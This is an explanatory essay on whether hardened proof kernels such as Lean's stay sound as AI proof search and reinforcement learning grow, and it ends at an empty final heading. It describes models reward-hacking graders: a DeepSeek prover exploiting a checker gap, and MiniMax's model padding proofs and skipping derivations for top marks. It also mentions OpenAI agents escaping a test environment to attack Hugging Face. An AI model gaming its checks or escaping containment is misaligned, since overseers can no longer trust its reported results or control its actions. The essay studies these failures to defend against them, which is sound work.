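# Whether hardened formal proof checkers stay reliable as AI search against them grows

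## How a proof is checked and what search pressure means

A proof assistant is a program for writing mathematical definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language precise enough for a computer to check each step. Lean is one of the most widely used. In *The State of Lean* (2026), Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, counts Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI among its industrial users. AI systems now write many Lean proofs, and a small program inside Lean, called the kernel, accepts or rejects each one.

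The arrangement works because checking a proof is far easier than finding one. As Barendregt and Wiedijk explain in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics*, no program can decide in general whether a statement has a proof, but a program can always decide whether a given text is a proof of a given statement. The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn, whose Automath system pioneered proof checking in the late 1960s, compared finding and checking proofs to the jobs of a professor and a student. In *Checking Mathematics with Computer Assistance*, he wrote that the professor does the harder work but picks the topics, while the student "is supposed to digest whatever is served to him". A checker must likewise handle whatever it receives, which matters more now than when de Bruijn wrote, because AI systems can submit millions of candidate proofs and their developers can train them solely on whether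 the checker passed the result.

Some people think that once developers have hardened a kernel, no amount of search can fool it. Others answer that the kernel is only one part of the checking procedure, and that search can still exploit the formal statement and the surrounding software.

### One small theorem, from source text to verdict

Take the theorem that "p and q" implies "q and p". A Lean user could write it like this:

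```
theorem swap (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p := by
  intro h
  exact ⟨h.2, h.1⟩
```

The first line names and states the theorem. The other two lines are tactics, which are commands that build a proof. The second line introduces the assumption "p and q" and names it h, and the third supplies the second half of h followed by the first half.

Lean's parser turns these characters into a syntax tree. The elaborator, a much larger piece of software, then translates the tree into Lean's core language. It expands notation (the symbol ∧ becomes a defined term, `And`), fills in whatever the user left implicit, and runs the tactics. Two expressions come out, here slightly abbreviated:

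```
statement:   ∀ (p q : Prop), And p q → And q p
proof term:  fun p q h => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

Lean's logic is a type theory, in which every expression has a type. The number 3 has the type "natural number", and a proof has the proposition it proves as its type. For example, the proof that "p and q" implies "q and p" is a function that takes two propositions, p and q, and a proof of "p and q", and returns a proof of "q and p". Checking the proof means checking the type of that function.

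According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, ammkrn's guide for people who write their own checkers, the kernel first checks that the name is new, that the stated type really is a type, and that it contains no dangling variables. Then it works out the type of the proof term, starting with its innermost parts. Since `h` proves `And p q`, `And.right h` proves `q` and `And.left h` proves `p`. `And.intro` joins a proof of one thing and a proof of another into a proof of both, in that order, so the whole expression proves `And q p`. Finally, the kernel compares this inferred type with the type the user stated, and here they match. If the user had forgotten to swap the halves, the inferred type would have been `And p q`, and Lean would have reported an error.

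The kernel may unfold definitions and compute when it compares the two types, so they need not match symbol for symbol. This lets it settle 2 + 2 = 4 by calculation. It also has to enforce the rules for inductive types, which users define by listing the ways to build their members (a natural number is either zero or the successor of another natural number). These jobs take much more code than the small example suggests.

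The last step is to check which axioms the proof relies on. When the kernel accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the definitions and axioms in force, but anyone can declare a new axiom. Lean users mark a gap in a proof with the word `sorry`, and Lean accepts the gap as an axiom. The editor still shows tick marks beside a theorem when an earlier lemma it relies on has such a gap. Lean's manual, in *Validating a Lean Proof*, therefore recommends printing the full list of axioms behind a result. The three standard ones are the axiom of choice, a principle that equivalent propositions are equal, and a rule about quotients. Any other axiom on the list needs an explanation. For `swap` the list is empty, so the verdict is "accepted, with no axioms".

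### Why only the kernel was meant to need trust

If a tactic has a bug and builds a nonsensical proof term, the kernel rejects the term and the user loses some time. Users can therefore write their own Lean tactics, however elaborate, without anyone vetting them. The kernel is about 8,000 lines of C++, by de Moura's count, and everything else only produces terms for it to check.

The idea of isolating the part of a proof checker that must be correct goes back to the British computer scientist Robin Milner. His first checker, Stanford LCF of 1972, stored every proof in full and ran out of memory. In its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner kept only the theorems and discarded the proofs, which Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* compares to "a mathematics lecturer using a small blackboard". To stop users from declaring a theorem without proving it, Milner made "theorem" a protected data type in the programming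 language ML. Only the rules of inference could produce a value of that type, so any theorem produced by a user's program had been derived by legitimate steps.

De Bruijn instead wanted to keep the whole low-level proof, so that a sceptic could check it again with a separate program. The proof may run to megabytes, but the program only has to test whether each step obeys a small number of rules, so it can be small enough for a mathematician to inspect. Barendregt and Wiedijk named this the de Bruijn criterion. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, insists that the two ideas are alternatives, though people often conflate them. A sceptic facing an LCF-style system has to trust its kernel, because the system outputs no proof that can be checked elsewhere. Lean keeps its proof terms and can export them, so it follows de Bruijn's approach. Several people have written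 independent checkers for it, of which nanoda, written in Rust, is the best known.

Robert Pollack (1997) argued in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof* that a reader who cannot follow an enormous formal proof can read and understand the small checker instead, and so come to believe the proof indirectly. This works only if the checker is shorter than the proof. Pollack repeats J Moore's remark about the older prover NQTHM that, for years, a sceptic would have done better to read all the proofs than the program, because the program was longer. A checker with eight thousand lines of C++ is short for software, but still rather long for a mathematician to read and be convinced by.

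The trusted base is everything that must be right for an accepted proof to mean what people take it to mean. Besides the kernel, it includes the logic, the compiler that built the kernel, the operating system and the hardware. De Bruijn considered much the same list and saw no way to guarantee correctness absolutely, though he thought computers were better than humans at mechanical checking in every respect. Users don't have to trust the elaborator to build the proof, but they do have to trust its translation of the *statement*, because the kernel cannot check whether `And q p` is what the user meant.

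### What a proof of False does

Lean's logic contains a proposition called `False`, which has no proof. Calling the logic consistent means that, without extra axioms, no expression has the type `False`. A soundness bug is an error that lets a checker accept something that is not a proof in its logic. People usually demonstrate one by getting the checker to accept a supposed proof of `False`.

The reason is that, in logic, anything follows from a contradiction. Lean implements this rule as a function that takes a proof of `False` and returns a proof of any proposition the user names. Someone with one accepted proof of `False` can therefore prove both Fermat's last theorem and its negation in one line each. In July 2026 the Lean team fixed a bug in which the kernel failed to type-check some parameters of certain nested inductive types. A hostile program could use the bug to get a proof of `False`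 "or any other theorem" accepted, according to Lean's 4.32.2 release note (2026).

Such a bug lets a submitter prove `False`, from which any statement follows. If the submitter might have found the bug, we can no longer infer from the kernel's acceptance that a statement has a valid proof, whatever the statement is. An ordinary mathematical mistake affects only one theorem and the results that depend on it. Proofs that honest authors have already written will almost always pass again once someone has repaired the kernel.

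### Three ways for an accepted proof to be worthless

Pollack split the problem of believing a formal proof into two questions, "Is it a theorem?" and "What theorem is it?", and assumed that the logic was consistent. An AI search could in principle find a fault in the logic too, so it is better to treat consistency as a separate question.

**Is the logic consistent?** A kernel that correctly implements an inconsistent logic would accept a proof of `False`. This nearly happened with HOL, a descendant of LCF. Its rule for introducing definitions seemed obviously correct until Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones independently found a flaw in it. According to Gordon, a user could define a constant to equal a formula that was true for some types and false for others, and then derive that the constant was both true and false. Adding conditions to the rule fixed the flaw.

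There is good evidence that Lean's logic is consistent, but it depends on the consistency of set theory. Mario Carneiro proved an earlier version of the logic consistent, provided that ordinary set theory remains consistent with the addition of certain very large infinite sets called inaccessible cardinals. Bresolin and Mamino, in *Reflections on Trusting Lean*, describe the two systems as equiconsistent, meaning that if either is consistent, so is the other. Few logicians expect either to be inconsistent. But Lean 4, the current version, added features that changed the theory, and Carneiro (2024), in *Lean4Lean*, warns that the original proof no longer applies to it directly.

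**Does the kernel implement the logic correctly?** This depends on the kernel's code. Carneiro notes that nobody reported a soundness bug in the Lean 3 kernel in its release history. The developers then extended the kernel for Lean 4, largely for speed, with additions such as fast arithmetic on big numbers, and some soundness bugs got in.

**Does the formal statement mean what its author intended?** No kernel can check this, because the intended meaning is an idea in someone's head. Pollack notes that a reader can skip the proof and check only the statement, its assumptions and all the definitions they depend on, though there can be many layers of these. If an earlier line in the file had redefined the symbol ∧ to mean "or", the kernel could accept a valid proof of a theorem that looks like `swap` but means something else. Paulson worries less about this in pure mathematics, where most of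 the definitions already exist, than in fields such as computer security, where someone has to decide how to model the world and may do so in a way that favours the desired result.

### Exploits and search pressure

An exploit is an input that the checking procedure accepts although the intended claim has not been proved. If A is the set of inputs the procedure accepts and P is the set of inputs that prove the intended claim, then the set of exploits is E = A \ P. This definition applies whatever the cause and whether or not the exploit was intentional, so E includes both a term accepted because of a kernel bug and a flawless proof of a badly worded statement. Lean's manual sorts proofs into "honest" and "malicious" ones and puts all unreviewed AI output in the second group, for which it recommends comparator, Lean's official tool for checking untrusted proofs against a trusted statement.

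Search pressure is the total optimisation aimed at getting a pass. It has three sources, and the simplest is the number of attempts. If each attempt lands in E with probability ε, independently of the others, then the chance that at least one of n attempts does so is

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at one in a million, a thousand attempts give a chance of about 0.1%, a million give 63%, and ten million give more than 99.99%. With ε at exactly zero, the chance stays at zero forever. (Independence is generous to the searcher. Samples from one model resemble each other, so a million of them may amount to far fewer real tries.)

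A stronger model raises ε itself. It can read the kernel's source code, guess which condition the programmers forgot, and test that guess directly, while blind sampling might never find the bug. People already use models this way to find bugs and report them. In July 2026, Patrick Hulin found a soundness bug in Lean's kernel with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean's 4.32.1 release note (2026). An attacker could exploit that bug only by running hostile code in the same process as the kernel.

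The third source is reinforcement learning, a kind of training that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward. If the reward is the checker's verdict, a real proof and an exploit earn the same. Let t be the chance that an attempt produces a real proof. Exploits then make up a share

ε / (ε + t)

of all the rewarded attempts. On an easy theorem, with t at one in ten and ε still at one in a million, that share is about one in 100,000, and training mostly teaches the model to prove things. On a problem far beyond the model, with t at one in a billion, exploits make up 99.9% of the successes. On a false statement t is zero (as long as the logic is consistent), so every success is an exploit. The pressure towards E is therefore worst on hard open problems and on conjectures that happen to be false, which is awkward, since those are the cases where people would most like to rely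 on the checker.

Search pressure makes no difference if E is empty. Otherwise, the chance of hitting E as search grows depends on how hard its members are to find and on whether developers remove them faster than searchers reach them. Developers harden a checker to try to empty E in advance. They fix known bugs, add explicit checks for conditions the code previously assumed, and test the checker against deliberate attack. Lean's 4.33.0 release notes (August 2026) list several soundness fixes of this kind, along with changes that make the kernel verify more of its own assumptions and check the types of local variables sooner.

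## The case that a hardened kernel withstands any amount of search

If hardening removes every bug from the kernel, a very capable AI will fail to exploit it just as a weak one does. Leonardo de Moura defended the kernel along these lines in his March 2026 essay *Who Watches the Provers?*. Jason Rute, a researcher in machine learning for theorem proving, had made a similar argument the year before.

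Rute was answering a more pessimistic post on Lean's discussion forum. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, an AI model trained to write Lean proofs, had just been found using an exploit. In *A more robust RL pipeline?*, GasStationManager (2025), the developer of a checking tool called SafeVerify, argued that if a checker has a flaw, a model that explores enough will find it, and training will reward the model for using it, which leaves developers "in a constant arms race". Rute doubted that there would always be bugs to find. He told GasStationManager that a well-built pipeline would expose "just a small amount of heavily inspected code".

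The full argument goes like this:

1. A result counts only if the kernel accepts a complete formal proof of a statement that someone fixed beforehand.
2. If the kernel is sound, acceptance shows that a proof exists, whoever or whatever proposed it.
3. A better proposer therefore changes only the order in which candidates arrive.
4. A kernel of a few thousand lines has finitely many bugs, and each repair is permanent.
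5. Checking is repeatable, so after a repair anyone can run old proofs through the better kernel.

If all five hold, the arms race ends, because attackers run out of bugs and developers keep every repair.

### Leaving little to attack

The DeepSeek exploit did not need a kernel bug. Lean's front end dropped the theorem, and lean4checker, a tool that runs the kernel again over compiled files, reported no errors because it had no proof to examine. Rute (2025), in *A better Lean checker*, proposed to close such gaps with three checks on the low-level terms that Lean exports. A trusted kernel would check every proof term. The tool would also trace the axioms behind each result from the terms themselves, since the user command that lists axioms had had bugs. Finally, it would compare the theorem with a reference copy of the statement, written independently of the solution. Carneiro agreed that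 some such comparison is necessary, because an empty file can pass every test of being well formed.

Rute didn't mind if the tool rejected a few valid proofs, as long as it never accepted an invalid one. If it did, he wanted Lean's developers to treat the failure like a kernel bug, even if the cause was outside the kernel. Comparator now does much of what he asked for.

De Moura applied the same principle in August 2026, after someone found a kernel bug that an attacker could reach only through metaprogramming, meaning code that changes how Lean processes its input. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming, which de Moura called misguided in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). "Soundness cannot depend on an untrusted component refusing to build a bad term," he wrote. An attacker can also skip the elaborator by writing compiled files directly, so the kernel has to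 reject bad declarations on its own.

Rute qualified his position. He thought perfect trust was hard, wanted people to keep looking for the weakest link, and made an exception for someone finding "a true bug in the actual kernel". GasStationManager conceded that trusting only the kernel and the standard axioms "might even be enough, for now", but pointed out that some users also want guarantees about running code, and so must trust the compiler. For plain mathematics, then, the two mostly disagreed about the kernel itself.

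### One witness or every input

*Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (Kang and Kim, 2026) uses standard notation from logic to explain why a sound kernel's reliability should not depend on the skill of whoever writes the proofs.

Start with a relation R(a, w) that a program can decide, which means that for any a and w the program says yes or no after finitely many steps. Think of a as a problem and w as a candidate answer. Two kinds of statement follow:

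```
Σ₁:   ∃w R(a, w)     some w passes the check
Π₁:   ∀w R(a, w)     every w passes the check
```

A program that decides R can also decide its opposite, so "every w fails the check" is a Π₁ statement too. The letters come from an older notation in which logicians wrote "or" as a sum (Σ) and "and" as a product (Π). A claim that something exists works like an endless "or", and a claim about everything works like an endless "and". The subscript 1 means there is one block of quantifiers. Two of the same kind in a row still count as one block, because a single number can encode a pair of numbers.

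Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is a Π₁ statement. A computer can test any given even number, but proving the conjecture requires an argument that covers all of them. Its negation is a Σ₁ statement, which a single counterexample (a "witness") would prove.

Now write Prf(p, σ) for "p is a proof of the sentence σ", which a checker can decide. The claim that σ has a proof is

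```
∃p Prf(p, σ)
```

and so it is Σ₁. One proof settles it, and the ten million failed attempts that came before take nothing away from that proof.

Program safety has the opposite form. Write Viol(P, x, s) for "program P, run on input x for s steps, has done something forbidden". The step count is there because a program might run forever, and nobody can decide what it does by waiting. Safety is then the Π₁ statement

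```
∀x ∀s ¬Viol(P, x, s)
```

A defender wants this to be true of every input, while an attacker needs only one input that breaks it.

Kang and Kim use the distinction to compare two events of 2026. In July, OpenAI agents escaped from an isolated test environment, and about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In October, OpenAI published over 700 mathematical manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, by a model that had worked on roughly 4,000 problems. Both systems ran the same loop, in which a statistical model proposes candidates and a deterministic check keeps what works. OpenAI had tested its environment before July, but each passed test confirmed only one instance of a claim about every input, and the agents found a counterexample. In October, one witness was enough for each problem. The problems on which the model found nothing used some computing time, and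 no mathematician would take its failure to find a proof as evidence that none exists.

### What a better proposer can change

Kang and Kim prove that no model, however good, gets around these limits. They call this result Proposer Independence.

Let Y be the set of problems that have an answer, so that a is in Y exactly when ∃w R(a, w). For proofs, Y is the set of provable sentences. A proposer is any computable function π, where π(a, k) is the k-th candidate it offers for problem a. A budget b(a) limits how many candidates it may offer. The procedure H checks these candidates in order, answers "yes" at the first success, and answers "no" if all of them fail. A second procedure, H∞, does the same with no budget. Then:

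- H always finishes. H∞ may run forever.
- If H answers "yes", then a really is in Y, and the candidate it found is the witness.
- If no program can decide Y, then H wrongly answers "no" for infinitely many problems in Y.
- If the proposer eventually offers every possible candidate, H∞ finds an answer whenever there is one and otherwise never stops.

A "yes" from H is always right, because H outputs "yes" only after some w has passed the check, and being in Y means that some w passes. This argument doesn't depend on how π picks its candidates, so it holds for random typing, for a model trained on every proof ever written, and for an adversary.

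H must wrongly answer "no" on infinitely many problems. If it did so on only finitely many, someone could put those problems in a table and build a new program that checks the table first and runs H on everything else. This program would always be right, so it would decide Y, which contradicts the assumption that no program can. Logicians showed in the 1930s that this assumption holds for proofs. A better model will find more proofs within a given budget, but its failure to find one is never evidence that none exists.

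This result is correct and, as Kang and Kim acknowledge, rests on old ones. It provides what the second and third steps of the case for kernels need, provided that the checking program decides the relation we care about, Prf(p, σ). An actual kernel decides its own relation, which we can call K(p, σ). The theorem guarantees that when the search reports success, the kernel accepts something. To conclude that Prf(p, σ) holds, we also need to know that the kernel is sound, meaning that whatever it accepts is a proof.

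The same theorem applies to K with `False` as the sentence, and here it favors the attacker. If a bug lets the kernel accept some proof of `False`, a proposer with unlimited search, which eventually offers every possible file, is certain to offer that proof.

In practice, no attacker can try every candidate, so the order of the search matters a great deal. There are 2^8,000,000 possible one-megabyte files, a number with about 2.4 million digits. But if the kernel has a bug, a skilled model might find a working exploit in its first thousand attempts just by trying candidates in a better order.

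### Soundness is itself a claim about every input

The soundness claim for `False` is that, for every file p and every number of steps s, the kernel does not accept p as a proof of `False` within s steps. This is a Π₁ statement about a program, like the claim that nothing escapes from a sandbox. Kang and Kim make this point when they list the verifier's soundness among the conditions that any proof depends on, and they add that nobody has a certificate for Lean's current kernel.

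Mathematicians who use a kernel thus get a conclusive witness for each theorem only if the kernel accepts no invalid proofs, which no witness can establish. Relying on that claim is reasonable because every theorem in Lean depends on the same few thousand lines, so people can concentrate their effort there, whereas each new piece of ordinary software needs its own safety claim. But testing, including deliberate attack by a strong AI, supports the claim about the kernel only in the way that checking even numbers supports Goldbach's conjecture, since each failed attack shows only that one file doesn't work. People still accept proofs on the basis of these failed attacks, as OpenAI relied on its test environment until July.

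Real computers are finite, so one might object that a defender could in principle check every state. A machine with n bits of memory has at most 2ⁿ states, and checking them all would amount to a proof. Kang and Kim accept this but reply that it doesn't help a defender, because n runs into the billions. An attacker doesn't have to check every state, since finding one bad state is enough.

It may still be possible to know whether Lean's kernel is sound, despite Turing's theorem. The theorem rules out a single procedure that sorts *all* programs into safe and unsafe, but a person may well find a proof for one particular program. The usual method is to find a property that holds when the program starts, still holds after every step, and excludes the forbidden outcome. Such a proof covers all inputs without listing them. So people could in principle meet the condition in the argument's second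 step, though not by search and testing alone.

GasStationManager preferred to assume that the checker has bugs and to design training around that. He suggested mixing "canaries", theorem statements known to be false, into the training problems. If the model "proves" one, the developers know the checker has a bug, though a canary that goes unproved is only weak evidence that the checker is sound. Rute thought a model might not bother with a blatantly false statement and would more likely cheat on one that looked plausible. GasStationManager worried that if developers threw away every model that fell for a canary, they might end up with models that had learned to avoid canaries, though he didn't know whether this was realistic. He still thought canaries were worth having, because in the usual training setup a model that breaks the checker gets its reward without anyone noticing.

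### Finite does not mean few

The fourth step is about engineering rather than logic. Any program of fixed length has finitely many mistakes. One mistake may allow endlessly many exploits, since an attacker can rename things or pad the file, but fixing the mistake itself removes them all.

Thomas, a Lean metaprogrammer who co-wrote *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug?* (September 2026), argues that "Lean is finite," so there are only finitely many places where an AI could hide an exploit in it, and that number doesn't grow as models become more capable. He thinks the Lean community might "win the race" to an airtight proof assistant, but he isn't counting on it and expects people and AIs to find more soundness bugs.

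Firefox's developers have made the same argument about a much bigger program. In early 2026 they used Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 to look for security holes, which led to fixes for 22 security-sensitive bugs. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that the next round, using an early version of a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, led to fixes for 271 vulnerabilities. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, concluded that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all", according to The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*.

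He may turn out to be right. But anyone who had taken the first 22 as a sign that few were left would have been wrong by a factor of at least twelve. The number of bugs a search finds depends on the searcher as well as the code. Firefox is vastly larger than Lean's kernel, so nobody should expect hundreds of soundness bugs in Lean, but estimating how many remain is just as difficult. Even if the kernel has exactly N bugs, nobody knows N, so nobody can tell when the last one has been fixed. The Next Web also quotes Mozilla as saying that it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. That is encouraging for Lean, since experts have been reading its kernel for years, but it also suggests that experts can miss many bugs they are capable of finding.

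### When a repair is permanent

There is a good argument that some repairs last. If developers add a check that can only reject inputs, the set A of inputs that the kernel accepts can only shrink, so the check cannot create an exploit unless its code does something drastic like corrupting memory. Some of Lean's recent hardening is of this kind. When a user defines an inductive type, the kernel generates a function for reasoning about it by induction, and it used to install this function without checking it again. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), the kernel now checks the function's type and computation rules, and this check rejects only declarations that were already malformed.

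Lean's developers also keep old exploits as tests. After the July bug, they added the exploit to the Kernel Arena, a public set of tests for Lean kernels, so someone should notice if a later change makes it work again.

Still, a bug described as fixed may be only partly repaired. De Moura and his colleagues pushed their first fix for the July bug, the missing type check on parameters, an hour after the report. A follow-up soon closed a related gap by making the kernel also verify that these parameters actually behave as parameters, which is a stricter condition. The speed of both changes speaks well of the developers.

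A bug in the kernel's test for whether a term is a proposition is more awkward for the permanence claim. When the test was inconclusive, it returned "no" instead of rejecting the term, and the kernel then skipped a safeguard. The developers corrected the test, but another file in the kernel contained a copy of the old version, which they had to correct separately, according to the Lean Language Reference. Both corrections shipped in the same August release. If nobody had noticed the copy, the developers would have had good reason to consider the bug fixed while it remained in the second file.

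Changes that do more than make the kernel reject more proofs can add bugs. One of the August fixes replaced a cache that the kernel used to avoid repeating comparisons, because the old cache made some answers depend on which comparisons had come before. Making a kernel faster is a good reason to change it, since a checker that takes a month to run isn't much use, but every such change can enlarge A.

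How much does this damage the argument? Suppose the kernel starts with N bugs and each repair introduces a new one with probability r. The expected number of repairs before none are left is

N / (1 − r).

With ten bugs and one repair in five going wrong, that comes to 12.5 repairs. So imperfect repairs delay the removal of the last bug but don't prevent it, as long as r stays below one. New features and optimisations are a bigger threat, because they add bugs at a rate that doesn't fall as the old ones disappear. The fourth step therefore works for a kernel that developers change only to make repairs or add checks, and Lean's kernel isn't frozen in this way yet. Even a frozen kernel would depend on other code. Lean 4.34.0 requires a newer version of its library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in older versions could make Lean accept false results in rare cases, according to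 the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026).

### Checking old proofs again

The last step, rerunning old proofs through the repaired kernel, is the most practical, and it makes the other steps easier to accept. If a kernel turns out to have had a bug for three years, rechecking the proofs from those years will expose any that exploited it, because a proof that needed the bug will fail. After the July bug, a security advisory carried by Openwall (2026) told organisations using Lean for security-critical work to recheck their existing proofs this way.

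Rechecking a proof later takes little work if people save the right file. Lean can export a proof as plain data that lists declarations and their terms. Thomas calls this file an "inert channel" between an attacker and a reader because it contains no executable code, so opening it cannot run anything. Anyone can load it into a fresh copy of Lean years later.

People who save only the source text are worse off. *Is truth futureproof?*, by Martens, Tosch and colleagues, points out that machine-checked proofs are software and can break as they age, which makes the check harder to reproduce. A Lean source file depends on tactics and library lemmas that other people keep changing. The tools for rechecking change too. Lean 4.34.0 renamed the function they use to replay a file through the kernel, though the old name still works for now. A newer kernel may also reject an old proof for reasons unrelated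 to truth. Since August, the kernel has limited the whole numbers it computes with to 128 megabytes each, unless the user raises the limit. Someone has to find out why a proof was rejected before concluding that it was fake.

Rute ranked the ways of checking a proof, from quick feedback in the editor to rebuilding everything from scratch and replaying it through the kernel. He called the full replay the gold standard but slow and expensive, so he suggested running it every night or week and on final results, with faster checks in between. If the full check contradicted a faster one, that would reveal a bug or an exploit. Chris Bailey, who wrote the independent checker nanoda, agreed that full replay suits a high-profile theorem but thought it too slow for an AI training loop.

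Rechecking helps less when the proofs were used to train a model. A mathematician who learns that a lemma was fake can withdraw it and whatever depended on it. If a model earned rewards for a thousand fake proofs, rechecking will show its developers which rewards were undeserved, but it won't undo the training. Rechecking also finds only the exploits of bugs that someone has since fixed, so a proof that exploits an undiscovered bug will pass the same kernel again.

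## How learned graders fail as search grows, and how a kernel differs

People who trust a hardened kernel usually contrast it with a learned reward model. Where no exact check exists, developers train a neural network to predict human or expert judgement and use its scores as the reward. Hardly anyone expects such a model to stay reliable under unlimited search. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) claims that proof kernels hold up under optimisation, while human raters, reward models and language models acting as judges all fail under enough of it. Good evidence supports the second half of that claim, although learned graders fail in more ways than the usual story of a slow decline suggests.

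### How the true score rises and then falls

To measure the damage, researchers need the true scores of many answers, and human judgement is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, defined the true score. They trained smaller "proxy" models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on pairs of answers ranked by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

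They did this in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the reward. To put the amount of optimisation on a scale, they used the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. For best-of-n they calculated it as

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

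with natural logarithms. For n = 1,000 that gives 6.91 − 1.00 = 5.91. Sixty times as many answers bring it only to about 10. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, so it goes from 2.43 to 3.16.

The gain in gold score over the original model then followed two curves:

```
best-of-n:                R(d) = d(α − β d)
reinforcement learning:   R(d) = d(α − β log d)
```

Roughly, α sets how fast the true score climbs at first and β sets how strongly the curve bends back down. The best-of-n curve is a parabola that peaks at d = α/(2β), and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain is gone at e (about 2.7) times that distance. The proxy score keeps climbing, so a developer who watches only the proxy sees steady progress.

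Gao and colleagues found these formulas by trying several on their data, which would normally justify some suspicion. But they chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

The decline is slow when measured in attempts. If a grader's true gain peaks at 1,000 attempts, the gain reaches zero when the KL divergence is four times as large, which takes about 50 billion attempts.

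Noise in the grader isn't enough to explain why the true score falls instead of leveling off. If the proxy's score were the true score plus independent, well-behaved noise, selection would partly favor answers with lucky noise, but the true score would still rise. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* simulates a case like this, in which a grader with a correlation of 0.5 to the truth delivers about half the gain of a perfect one, even with 4,096 candidates. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they held up better.

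### Why more data helps so little

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) corrected a detail by treating the KL formula as an upper bound rather than as an exact value, as Gao and colleagues had.

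A bigger gap in the 2022 work was the effect of training data, for which Gao and colleagues found no clean law. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They start from a simplified model in which the true reward of each possible answer is an independent draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Let M be the number of comparisons available for training the grader, K the KL budget, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. They prove that the true gain is at most

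σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

While K is the smaller term, more optimisation can bring more true gain. Once the logarithm is smaller, only more comparisons can raise the limit, and they raise it very slowly. To test this, Aouad and colleagues trained graders on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. The peak true gain grew roughly as √(log M). Taken at face value, that means 500 times as much data raises the peak by about 40%. (Their results clearly rule out growth as fast as √M. For the smallest grader they can barely tell √(log M) from log M.)

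The bound applies however the grader is trained, because in the simplified model M comparisons contain no information about answers that never appeared in them. Real graders do generalise to unseen answers, and the model allows for this only crudely, through p. Still, the bound seems to be the best theoretical reason for treating kernels differently. A learned grader is an estimate from limited evidence, and debugging it can't supply the missing evidence. A kernel's programmers wrote down the rules of a logic rather than estimating them, so its errors are programming mistakes, and a program can be free of those.

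### Top marks for bad proofs

The recent case closest to proof checking comes from MiniMax, a Chinese AI company that trains models to write olympiad proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Lean's kernel can't check prose, so MiniMax used a language model to grade each proof against a rubric. *MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training metrics for the company's M2 generation of models looked healthy for several hundred steps. The team then had an independent "expert judge" re-mark 30 proofs from steps 200 to 250 that had received top marks. The judge rated 17% of them correct, 50% partly correct and 33% incorrect. Its average score was 0.55, against 0.99 from the grader used in training.

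This judge was apparently another language model, since Chen and colleagues describe it as "prompted" with the problem, a reference solution and the rubric. It made mistakes of its own. It rejected one proof partly on the ground that 9 = (5² − 1)/(2² − 1), but the right-hand side is 8. That proof was still wrong, because it claimed that no odd square from 9 upwards can be written as (x² − 1)/(y² − 1) with x and y above 1, and 225 can, with x = 26 and y = 2. For a problem from the 2010 International Mathematical Olympiad, the judge concluded that the answer was "no", based on the false claim that 2⁵ leaves a remainder of −1 on division by 2011. The correct answer is "yes", although the proof under review hadn't established that. The percentages are therefore rough, but the training grader was still giving full marks to proofs with large gaps.

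*MaxProof*, a post on MiniMax's website, describes a model that learned what its grader rewarded. During training, its visible proofs grew from about 3,500 to 10,000 characters, and the share that opened with "We are given..." rose from about 10% to 90%. Phrases such as "it can be shown" appeared at critical points in place of the hard derivations. Over the same run, the share of proofs with a high training score but a low score from an independent grader rose from about 2.9% to 8.0%. MiniMax calls this a slow shift in the model's output that static tests of the grader could not fully expose.

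In Lean, the same trick wouldn't work, because a step skipped with `sorry` shows up on the list of axioms.

For the next generation, M3, the team rebuilt the grader in four layers:

1. Simple rules give zero to empty, overlong or looping answers before any judge sees them.
2. A separate model strips out fixed openings, step headings and "verification" sections.
3. Three judges score what remains, two with a rubric and one without.
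4. The lowest of the three scores becomes the reward.

The team accepted that taking the lowest score would reject more good proofs, because wrongly rejecting a proof only loses one candidate, while wrongly accepting one teaches the model to write more like it. When MiniMax used M3 to search for solutions to two olympiads, it also required two candidates with perfect scores before stopping early. Nine of the twelve final solutions had full marks, and an expert review found all nine complete and correct. That is an improvement, but nine proofs are too few to show how the new grader would fare after a much longer search.

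*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) uses a similar fix, accepting a proof only if all eight passes of its verifier approve it. Requiring agreement helps most when judges make different mistakes. If three judges each let through one bad proof in ten, all three would let through one in a thousand if their mistakes were independent, but one in ten if they all made the same mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a finding that nine leading AI judges together provide only about two votes' worth of independent information.

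### The same search against an exact checker

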